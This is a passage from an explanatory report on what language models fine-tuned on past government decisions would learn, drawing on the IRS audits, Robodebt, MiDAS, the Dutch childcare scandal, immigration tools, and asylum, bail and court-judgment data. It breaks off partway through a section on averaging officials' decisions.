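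The agency keeps its selection formulas confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it later changed the target. The pressures on it in 2026 favoured cheap audits of credits. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the IRS had cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 and that its headcount had barely recovered. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News). *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% to 26.5%. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) found that people on middle incomes were the least likely to face an audit.

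Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS was also giving AI more of the work, although it had not yet assessed the risks of some uses. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) relays an official's account of a pilot in which machine-learning models flag unusual returns and an AI agent works on the later stages of possible fraud cases, while a person still makes the decision.

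### What aim can a model read from past audits?

Instead of choosing a target, an agency could fine-tune a language model on old files that show which returns officials chose to audit. The officials' behaviour then becomes the target. Ideally, the model would also pick up what the officials were trying to achieve and apply that sensibly to new cases.

Suppose the files show that officials always audited people like the cashier before people like the plumber. Several combinations of what the officials were aiming for and what mistakes they made could have produced these files.

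| Officials' aim | Officials' error | Audited first if both audits cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recover overclaimed credits | None | Cashier |
| Recover the most tax per dollar of audit cost | None | Plumber |
| Recover the most unpaid tax | They think the plumber's chance of cheating is 10% | Cashier, until someone corrects the error |
| Recover as little tax as possible | None | Cashier |

In the third row, officials expect only $2,000 from the plumber, so they audit the cashier instead. The fourth row is absurd, but it fits the files as well as the others do. The rows lead to different audits once circumstances change, for example if software makes it as cheap to check a plumber's books as a child's address.

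Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how well they serve the person's aim, and a planner p, which turns that aim into choices and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting choices, π, where

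p(R) = π

For any choices π and any aim R, some planner p makes the equation true, because p can be a planner that makes the choices π whatever the aim is. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data doesn't help. In the tax example, watching officials after the costs had changed would rule out some rows of the table, but anyone could make a rejected aim fit again by assuming a different error.

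Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong answers. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the aim and the planner. Two of the shortest descriptions are that the officials have no aim and just make these choices, and that their only aim is to make these choices. A realistic account is longer, because it also has to specify which choices were mistakes. For any realistic account, there is also an opposite one of about the same length, in which the officials want the reverse of what they seem to want and always choose what serves that wish worst. The argument about simplicity is less secure than the proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

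Armstrong and Mindermann think people can work out each other's aims because they share assumptions about what others want and which mistakes they tend to make. Observing people's choices isn't enough to learn those assumptions. Elzayn and colleagues concluded that the IRS was seeking overclaimed credits partly from government documents that describe the purpose of its main EITC audit programme. They also found that simulated audits with that target closely matched the real ones.

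In the 2014 EITC audits, the IRS was not trying to collect as much unpaid tax as it could. A language model may still assume that this is what a tax agency wants, having learned it from the text it was trained on before fine-tuning.

A model can therefore imitate past audits without sharing the agency's aim, or having any aim at all. Fine-tuning rewards it for matching the recorded choices, and every row of the table fits those choices equally well. This matters little while new returns resemble the old ones, but more when Congress creates a new credit, audit costs change, or the agency lets an AI agent decide what to investigate next. The agency can't tell from the old files which aim the model will follow then. It can test the model on invented pairs like the cashier and the plumber, varying the costs and amounts so that the possible aims lead to different choices, but the results will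 only cover the kinds of case it thought to invent.

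## What happens when the recorded decisions were unlawful?

An agency's archive can hold hundreds of thousands of decisions that a court, or the agency itself, later found to be wrong or illegal. Fine-tuning a model on these decisions trains it to repeat them as correct answers. This can happen even if the agency chose fairly whom to check, because the error is in how it decided their cases. An unlawful rule also produces the same mistake every time, which makes the mistake easy for a model to learn.

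Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal all left archives like this. None involved a language model. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules written by people, while the Dutch tax administration used a model that learned from data. The three cases are good evidence of what a training set might contain, but any claim about how it would affect a language model is an inference.

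### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared these reports with tax records. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government's software took a person's income over a longer period and divided it evenly between the fortnights. If this suggested an overpayment, the person got a letter asking them to explain. The government recorded a debt against anyone who didn't send enough evidence.

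A hypothetical student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she studies, earns nothing, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this example, claimants can earn A$100 a fortnight before their benefit is reduced, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$20,800 / 26 = A$800 |
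| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (A$800 − A$100) = A$350 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × A$350 = A$4,550 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns A$800 every fortnight, so the false debts fell on people with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging was a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A model trained on these debts would learn that students and casual workers tend to owe the government money.

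The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Officials and ministers decided to treat an average as proof of a debt, and the software matched the records, calculated the averages and sent the letters. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, on how this happened. In late 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme, which probably helps to explain why the scheme lasted so long.

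By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging as a basis for debts in about 29 cases. The government did not follow those rulings or challenge them in court, and it conceded the point only in November 2019. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

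The government withdrew the averaged debts, promised refunds, and paid a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, which led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026. It includes A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the firm that funded the case. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered. It puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, which seems to add the withdrawn debts to the two settlements. In September, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax.

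### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to raise revenue as well as to reduce fraud. The agency was short of money at the time. In 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

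MiDAS looked for mismatches between claims and employers' records, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when it found one. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same for some multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS could not judge intent. Penalties ranged from two to four times the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of a supposed overpayment of $7,095.

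The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules. Much like Robodebt, it also averaged income, spreading a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $9,000 in the first nine weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to be earning $692 a week while unemployed.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

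| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from a review of about 22,000 findings, cited in the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023). Most of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, so the wrongful-finding rate in the formula for recorded offences can't be assumed to be small.

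In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but hadn't intended to commit fraud. These figures therefore don't mean that 85% of the accused were entitled to all the money they received, and an engineer who changed "fraud" to "nothing wrong" in every reversed case would create new errors.

The agency alone controlled the logic trees, so software companies don't bear all the blame. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. It also recommended that an examiner review the computer's decisions and that the questionnaire clearly state that a reply was required, but the agency did neither. Staff used the same logic trees when they decided cases by hand, which probably explains why reviewers reversed so many of those findings too. Training only on decisions with some human involvement would still leave thousands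 of false accusations in the data.

The agency refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In January 2024 a court approved a settlement for another $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), but it included only about 3,000 people. One reason it included so few is that people had to sue within six months of losing their money, so being left out of the settlement is not evidence of guilt.

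### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and paid the rest of the childcare bill themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax administration could reclaim the entire benefit for the year. For example, a family might have a bill of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000, but receipts for only €11,500. Under this all-or-nothing rule, the family would have to repay the full €10,000, compared with about €417 under a proportionate rule.

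This rule caused much of the harm. It came from the tax administration's interpretation of the law, not from software. The country's highest court for benefit disputes, part of the Council of State, upheld the rule for years, until it decided in October 2019 that the law allowed smaller repayments.

The Dutch tax administration used a risk model trained on earlier applications to score new ones, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Officials had also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. In 2018 the administration still held the second nationalities of 1.4 million people, years after it should have deleted them. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021.

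The model selected only some of the victims. Investigators also pursued whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the administration had a financial incentive to reclaim as much as it could, because the money recovered had to cover the cost of the extra fraud checks.

A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Before resigning, the government had promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for recognition as victims, and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them.

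The Dutch tax model learned from officials' earlier judgments, as did the fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. A language model trained on the resulting files would learn both whom officials suspected and how harshly they applied the repayment rule, and it would still learn that harshness if nationality were removed from the files.

### What stays in the files after a reversal

Michigan's files can contain both the original decision and the correction. Grant Bauserman received a fraud finding on 3 December 2014, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency seized his tax refund the following June. On 30 September 2015 the agency declared the finding "null and void", according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). An engineer who copied his file between the seizure and the reversal would have found a fraud decision followed by successful debt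 collection, which looks like strong confirmation of the fraud.

Some cases took longer than Bauserman's ten months. The agency took until August 2017 to finish reviewing findings that went back to October 2013. Lillian Scott was still contesting a 2014 fraud finding in May 2023, when the Court of Appeals gave her 30 days to apply for a review.

Scott's case also shows why "annulled" can be a poor label. The court had already thrown out two of the decisions against her because the agency had issued a "redetermination" without first issuing a determination. That procedural fault doesn't settle whether she had broken the rules.

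In 2020, the Australian government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. If an agency overwrites the old amount with a zero, an engineer can't tell a cancelled debt from one that someone paid off. The government appears to have kept more detail than that, because the 2026 settlement requires it to sort people by whether their debts relied on averaging, whether officials recalculated them, and whether it recovered any money.

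Dutch compensation is less useful for correcting the records, because parents could qualify for the €30,000 after a quick initial check that didn't establish how much benefit they should have received each year. Accusations can also spread to other databases. The Dutch tax administration kept a separate list of about 270,000 possible fraudsters, so correcting a benefit file wouldn't necessarily clear someone's name elsewhere.

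### Deleting the annulled decisions

Removing every annulled decision before training can distort the data in a new way. Suppose Robodebt letters go to 1,000 people. Of these, 400 send payslips, and officials correctly find that 200 of them were overpaid. The other 600 don't reply and all get debts calculated from averaged income, although only 120 of them were overpaid. In total, 320 of the 1,000 people, or 32%, were overpaid. A court then annuls the 600 debts based on averaging.

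| What the engineer does | Debts in the training data | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original decisions | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Deletes the annulled decisions | 200 of 400 | 50% |
| Changes the annulled debts to zero | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

Deleting the unlawful decisions leaves only the people who replied, which brings back the selective labels problem. Changing the debts to zero removes 120 real overpayments from the data, because the court found only that the government had no valid basis for its claims, which doesn't rule out that some people were overpaid.

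The right label depends on what the model is for. If it has to decide whether the agency can lawfully demand money on the evidence in the file, zero is correct for all 600. If it has to estimate how many people were overpaid, the engineer should mark all 600 as unknown and ask officials to recalculate a random sample from payslips.

That may be impossible years later. Many Australians struggled to find old payslips and bank statements. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), findings based on averaged wages made up 72% of the reversals among staff-handled cases reviewed by that May. The agency reversed those findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. Some reversals therefore reflect missing evidence, and an unknown number of the people cleared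 may have worked while claiming benefits.

Removing every decision from the Robodebt years would also throw away valid ones. Around 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got nothing from the 2021 settlement, largely because officials had worked out their debts from payslips and similar evidence. Developers can separate these cases only if each file records how officials calculated the debt as well as the amount.

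### Appeals and changes in the law

A usable training set would keep the original decision, every later one, their dates, and the reason for each change. It would also need a separate record of legal changes, because a single ruling can affect thousands of files that contain no reference to it.

Adding appeal outcomes to the data wouldn't be enough. The 29 tribunal rulings against averaging amount to about one for every 15,000 people with an averaged debt. Ordinary fine-tuning gives each file equal weight, so the 29 rulings would barely change what the model learned, even if an engineer recorded them all correctly. A lawyer, by contrast, would need to read only a few of them to see that the same objection applied to all the other averaged debts.

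Records of appeals that claimants lost can also be misleading. Before October 2019, Dutch parents who challenged an all-or-nothing repayment could lose in the highest court. Treating those judgments as reliable labels would train the model on a reading of the law that the same court later abandoned.

Someone with legal training has to work out how far back each ruling or new law applies, because a decision's date alone isn't enough to tell whether to change it. Australia's Federal Court declared that debts based only on averaging were "not validly made", which means they had been wrong from the start. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. Such a law normally governs later decisions, so it doesn't by itself show that an older one was unlawful.

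A language model that has not been fine-tuned on the old decisions could help with this. Officials could give it the statute and ask it to flag debts that rest only on an average, then check the results themselves. Fine-tuning on uncorrected files would probably make the model worse at this task, since the training would reward it for accepting averages as proof. A model trained on thousands of the agency's notices would also learn to copy their wording. Scott's fraud notice, which the court called "plainly deficient", accused her of having "intentionally misled and/or concealed information" without saying what she had done.

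The hardest records to correct are those of people who never appealed. In Michigan, people appealed only 4,955 of the roughly 68,000 fraud findings from the MiDAS years, or about 7%. The later review reversed around 44,000 of the findings that nobody had appealed. If the agency had corrected its files only after successful appeals, these would all still be labelled as fraud.

Their silence often had little to do with guilt. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because it sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and said she never received the questionnaires or the fraud findings. She learned of them only when she tried to claim benefits again in 2017. By then the agency had reconsidered her case and mailed her the result, but the letter had come back as undeliverable.

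## What would a model learn from immigration and court decisions?

Immigration and court files record what an official decided, but later events often don't show whether the decision was right. If a visa officer refuses a tourist, the tourist doesn't make the trip, so nobody finds out whether she would have gone home on time. According to *An inspection of overstayers*, a 2026 report by Britain's immigration inspectorate (ICIBI), it is hard to prove that visa refusals are effective, and easier to see where granting visas has led to problems.

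A model fine-tuned on such files can therefore predict officials' decisions very well and still be wrong about the applicants, and the agency has few facts to check it against. Most of the evidence on this comes from older sorting tools and statistical studies of judges. One experiment fine-tuned language models on human choices, but those choices came from survey participants, not officials.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

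In 2013 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a computer tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help officers decide whether to detain the people they arrest. The tool rates how likely a person is to flee and how dangerous they are. At first it could recommend release, release on bond (money the person forfeits if they don't turn up), detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor.

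*Velesaca v. Wolf*, a May 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerns a suit by immigrants detained by ICE's New York office. They alleged that ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend bond in 2015 and its ability to recommend release in mid-2017. That left detention as its only real recommendation. David Hausman, a political scientist who analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs, found signs of both changes. He also compared the office's decisions before and after June 2017.

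| Decision | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 16% | Under 2% |
| Bond set, all cases | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Released, low-risk cases | 40% | 3% |
| Bond set, low-risk cases | 7% | 1% |
| Detained without bond, low-risk cases | 53% | 96% |

The low-risk cases are people whom the tool itself rated as unlikely to flee and not dangerous.

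ICE denied having a policy of releasing nobody. It pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people its New York office arrested in fiscal 2019 had a conviction or pending charges. Judge Alvin Hellerstein answered that ICE hadn't shown any sudden change in whom it arrested around 2017, so arrestees' criminal histories couldn't explain the drop in releases. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed, and barred the office from being stricter than it had been before June 2017.

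The change to the tool may not have caused the drop. ICE's lawyers noted that the tool was leaving more decisions to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often. Perhaps someone decided to detain more people, and that decision led to both the change to the tool and the change in what officers did.

A 2022 settlement required ICE to consider each person's case individually. In 2025, Judge Hellerstein ruled that ICE's New York office was violating it. Newsday reported that between March 2022 and February 2025 the office released people in 0.8% of cases and set a bond in another 0.4%.

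Suppose an engineer fine-tuned a model on all the low-risk cases from 2013 to 2019 and left out the dates. Officials detained 775 of those 1,196 people without bond, so the model would learn a detention rate of about 65%, which doesn't match the office's rate in either period. If the engineer included the dates, the model would learn to detain 96% of low-risk people in recent cases. Either way, the agency couldn't use the files to check whether detention was necessary. The office released or set bond for only 12 low-risk people after June 2017, and there is no record of whether the people it detained would have attended their hearings if released.

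Immigration judges' bond rulings provide some outside evidence in these cases, and they would make better labels than ICE's own decisions. The plaintiffs said that judges granted bond to about 40% of the people who got a full bond hearing. The settlement also requires officers to document their assessment of each person, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. That gives a model more text to learn from, but if officers detain nearly everyone, most of that text will be justifications for detention.

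### British visa refusals that counted as risk

From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. The tool worked through a series of yes-or-no questions and automatically gave applicants from "suspect" nationalities a red rating. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that a nationality could get onto the suspect list by having many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and working illegally.

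A red rating brought more scrutiny. ICIBI's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* found that officers in Croydon were expected to decide 75 green visitor applications a day, or 25 red ones. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that is six minutes for each green application and 18 for each red one. An officer who wanted to approve a red application had to justify the decision to someone more senior, but managers didn't routinely have to review decisions that agreed with the rating.

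In January and February 2017, Croydon approved 96% of green visitor applications, 81% of amber ones and 49% of red ones. Red applications may have been weaker, so we can't tell from these figures how much difference the rating made. Inspectors warned of confirmation bias, and when they disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to defend those decisions. But Croydon approved a larger share of red settlement applications (72%) than of amber ones (62.5%), so officers evidently didn't always follow the colours.

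Suppose applicants from two countries are equally honest, and officers refuse 10% of them after a quick look and 20% after a long one. Applicants from the country that starts on the suspect list get the long look, so its refusal rate will be twice as high, and those refusals will help keep it on the list. This feedback loop is like the one in the urn model of policing, but it needs even less evidence. Police have to find a crime before the count goes up, whereas a refusal counted against a nationality even if the applicant had done nothing wrong.

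The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a hearing, and denied that the tool was discriminatory. *Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated that neither this tool nor its replacement used AI. The case is therefore evidence about the records, not about machine learning. Those records still exist, and a language model fine-tuned on them could learn to refuse the listed nationalities more often without seeing the list.

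Hardly any of the visitor refusals will have a correction on file. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* notes that people refused a visitor visa could not ask for an administrative review, in which the Home Office checks its own decision for errors. Students and some other applicants could, and in 2017–18 the Home Office overturned more than a quarter of the decisions it reviewed (1,787 of 6,470). People with good grounds were probably more likely to ask, so the error rate among all refusals open to review may have been lower. Visitor refusals have no reviews from which to make even a biased estimate.

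### Canada speeds up approvals

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses machine learning on visa applications. It started in 2018 with visitors from China and India, and IRCC (2022) announced that the system would cover all visitor applications from abroad. A spokesperson told Daily Hive that the department's tools "rely on machine learning to spot patterns in past decisions".

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes a system that sorts applications by complexity and lists its safeguards. The system can find an applicant eligible if the case is routine, for example because Canada approved the same person in the past ten years. An officer then checks for security and criminal problems and makes the final decision. The system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. Experts review its rules for discrimination,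 and officers fully review a share of the applications it found eligible.

These are good safeguards, and the British tool had nothing like the rule against negative recommendations. However, the full reviews can only catch people the system approved too easily. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 800 in each group deserve a visa. Officers used to be stricter with the second country, so the system fast-tracks 600 deserving people from the first country and only 300 from the second. A review of those 900 cases will find no mistakes. The other 500 deserving people from the second country have to wait for an ordinary decision, compared with 200 from the first.

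The department could find this out by having officers review a random sample of the applications that the system did not fast-track, without telling the officers how the system had sorted them. The comparison would still rely on officers' judgment, but it would include the people who missed out on fast-tracking.

Outsiders disagree with the department about how much the sorting matters. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo described to Daily Hive refusal reasons timestamped at exactly the moment the application was processed, which made him doubt that anyone had properly reviewed the case. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a University of Toronto study that found delays disrupting weddings, pregnancies and job offers, while the department's assessment rated such harms as moderate and reversible at most. IRCC replied that its tools are "primarily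 rules-based" and do not make or alter decisions. That is consistent with what it told Daily Hive if machine learning suggests the rules and staff approve them. But a rule learned from past decisions can reflect the preferences of the officers who made them, even after an expert has read it and judged it reasonable.

### Asylum claims and the judges who hear them

Asylum decisions are supposed to depend on whether the applicant has good reason to fear persecution, but they also depend heavily on who decides. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed hundreds of thousands of American decisions. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and 88% before another. Nationally, female judges granted asylum 44% more often than male judges.

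Some of these gaps could come from differences between the cases, but courts generally assign cases without regard to their merits, so a gap of 83 percentage points is very hard to explain that way. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found large differences between judges even after accounting for nationality, legal representation and other factors.

Even the order of cases seems to affect decisions. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found in *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) that asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had just approved the previous one. This is probably because judges don't expect several strong claims in a row.

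Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, predicted outcomes with about 80% accuracy from only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right more than half the time, but 80% is still high for a model with no information about what happened to the applicant. A language model trained on files that include judges' names could likewise learn to rely on the judge and the applicant's nationality instead of the facts of the case.

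Removing the judges' names creates a different problem. Suppose the two Miami judges heard the same number of Colombian claims, and the claims look alike to the model. The model would learn to grant asylum with a probability of 46.5%, the average of 5% and 88%. If the agency always took the likelier answer, it would refuse every claim, including those from applicants who used to have an 88% chance.

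Pressure from superiors can affect every decision-maker at once. In June 2026, EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* reported that British asylum decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" while officials cleared a backlog. Clearing a backlog also produces many recent files quickly, and an engineer unaware of the decline might think them ideal for training.

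### Bail

Bail is the strongest case for letting a model replace an official's judgment, because the decision can often be checked against a later outcome. If a judge releases a defendant until trial, that outcome is whether the defendant comes back to court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a conventional model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. It learned from what released defendants did, not from what judges decided. They estimated that following the model could cut crime, which they defined to include missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The model could also reduce racial disparities in who went to jail while achieving these gains.

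The judges made substantial mistakes. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the model rated as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court.

These are simulations, and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing lenient and strict judges, as in the contraction method. They also checked several kinds of crime, in case judges were worried about something other than missed court dates. But rearrests depend on where the police patrol, so the outcome data have some of the same faults as fraud records.

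Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' decisions, which is much closer to fine-tuning on court files. Ranking defendants by how likely a judge was to jail them would have worked better than the judges' own decisions, though not as well as ranking them by their predicted behaviour. This is perhaps the strongest evidence for training on officials' decisions. Judges know something about risk but apply it inconsistently, and a model of their decisions removes that inconsistency.

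Some judges have information that the model lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override a risk score. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. A court could try to train a model on the best judges' decisions. It can identify those judges only because released defendants' behaviour is on record, and an asylum agency has no comparable way to rank its staff.

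Judges may be inconsistent because of factors that aren't in the case file. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied detention decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. An algorithm given only a defendant's booking photo accounted for up to half of the variation they could predict in judges' decisions. Race and other demographics didn't explain this, nor did features psychologists already knew about, such as how trustworthy a face looks. Judges were less likely to detain people who looked well groomed or had fuller, heavier faces.

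A language model trained only on text has no access to the defendant's face. If a defendant's grooming were unrelated to anything in the file, its effect on judges' decisions would mostly average out over thousands of cases. But homeless defendants, for example, probably find it harder to look well groomed, and a file often records that someone has no address. The model could then learn to recommend jail for homeless people more often than their risk justifies. If the training files include photos and the model can process images, it could learn the judges' reaction to faces directly.

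### Judgments that courts don't publish

Bail decisions usually leave a short record. Full judgments contain much more text, which makes them attractive for training language models, but the collections engineers can download are incomplete.

The largest example is China Judgments Online, a website that the Supreme People's Court launched in 2013. The court soon required courts across the country to publish most of their judgments there, and the site grew to well over 100 million documents. The rules exclude divorces, child custody, crimes by minors, state secrets, most mediated settlements and anything else a court considers unsuitable. A model trained on the site would therefore learn from very few family cases, but could still answer a custody question fluently.

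Courts also fail to publish some judgments that the rules cover. *Mass Digitization of Chinese Court Decisions* (Liebman, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) examined more than a million documents from Henan province and found that publication rates varied widely between courts. Courts number their cases in sequence, so researchers can use gaps in the numbers to estimate how many judgments are missing, but they can't tell what those judgments contained.

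*Verdicts from China's Courts Used to Be Accessible Online* (Luo and Kellogg, 2022) describes how the authorities removed millions of documents, including politically sensitive ones, from the public website of Chinese court verdicts. Two engineers who downloaded the verdicts a few years apart could therefore train models on quite different records of the same courts.

Suppose citizens bring 1,000 lawsuits against local governments and win 200 of them. The courts publish 90% of the government's 800 wins but only 30% of its losses. Their website then has 720 judgments for the government and 60 for citizens, and a model trained on them learns that citizens win 7.7% of the time instead of 20%. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here officials know all the outcomes and choose which ones to publish.

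Missing judgments are a problem outside China too, because courts in many countries publish only a selection and parties to civil cases often settle before there is a judgment. The German justice ministries partly avoid this problem by training their model on unpublished court papers, but this puts more personal data in the training set.

Judges write judgments after they have made up their minds, so if a judge disbelieves an asylum seeker, the summary of the facts will probably dwell on the inconsistencies in her story. In *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions*, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) point out that many studies claiming to predict judgments use text that didn't exist until the court had decided. This is the same kind of leak as in the Dutch household register, because a new claim doesn't come with a judge's summary.

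### Fine-tuning on choices about kidneys

The bail and asylum studies show what is in officials' decisions, but not whether a language model would adopt the officials' priorities. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with choices about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave the patients' ages, how much they drank and how many people depended on them.

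The researchers used choices from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They fine-tuned four open language models on each person's first 30 choices, only 3,960 examples in total, and tested them on the last 10. Before fine-tuning, the models matched the human choice 54–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Afterwards they matched it 69–77% of the time, and the best model did about as well as a decision tree trained on the same choices.

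The training changed the models' priorities as well as their scores. Before it, they favoured the lighter drinker less often than people did, and afterwards about as often. They also became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependants, which brought them closer to people's choices. So a few thousand examples are enough to change how a language model weighs one person's claim against another's, and most agencies have far more files than that.

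An agency that avoids fine-tuning doesn't get a neutral model. In a related test without fine-tuning, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient regardless of health or drinking habits, whereas people were willing to make exceptions. Training on officials' decisions might therefore replace a crude priority with a more sensible one.

The experiment's participants weren't officials, and the choices they were given left out medical compatibility and most of what a real file contains. The same 132 people supplied both the training and the test choices, so the results don't show how well the models would match anyone else. No one could say which choices were correct, though that is equally true of many asylum decisions.

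Dickerson and colleagues also ran a version in which people could choose to flip a coin. None of the four models did so before fine-tuning, but all of them often did afterwards. They had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not how to predict when. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted to flip a coin.

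### Averaging many officials

As with the 100 benefit claims in the first section, training on many decisions can average out the quirks of individual officials. A simple way to write this is to imagine that official j gives each case a score and refuses if the score is high enough:

score = c + b + sⱼ + e

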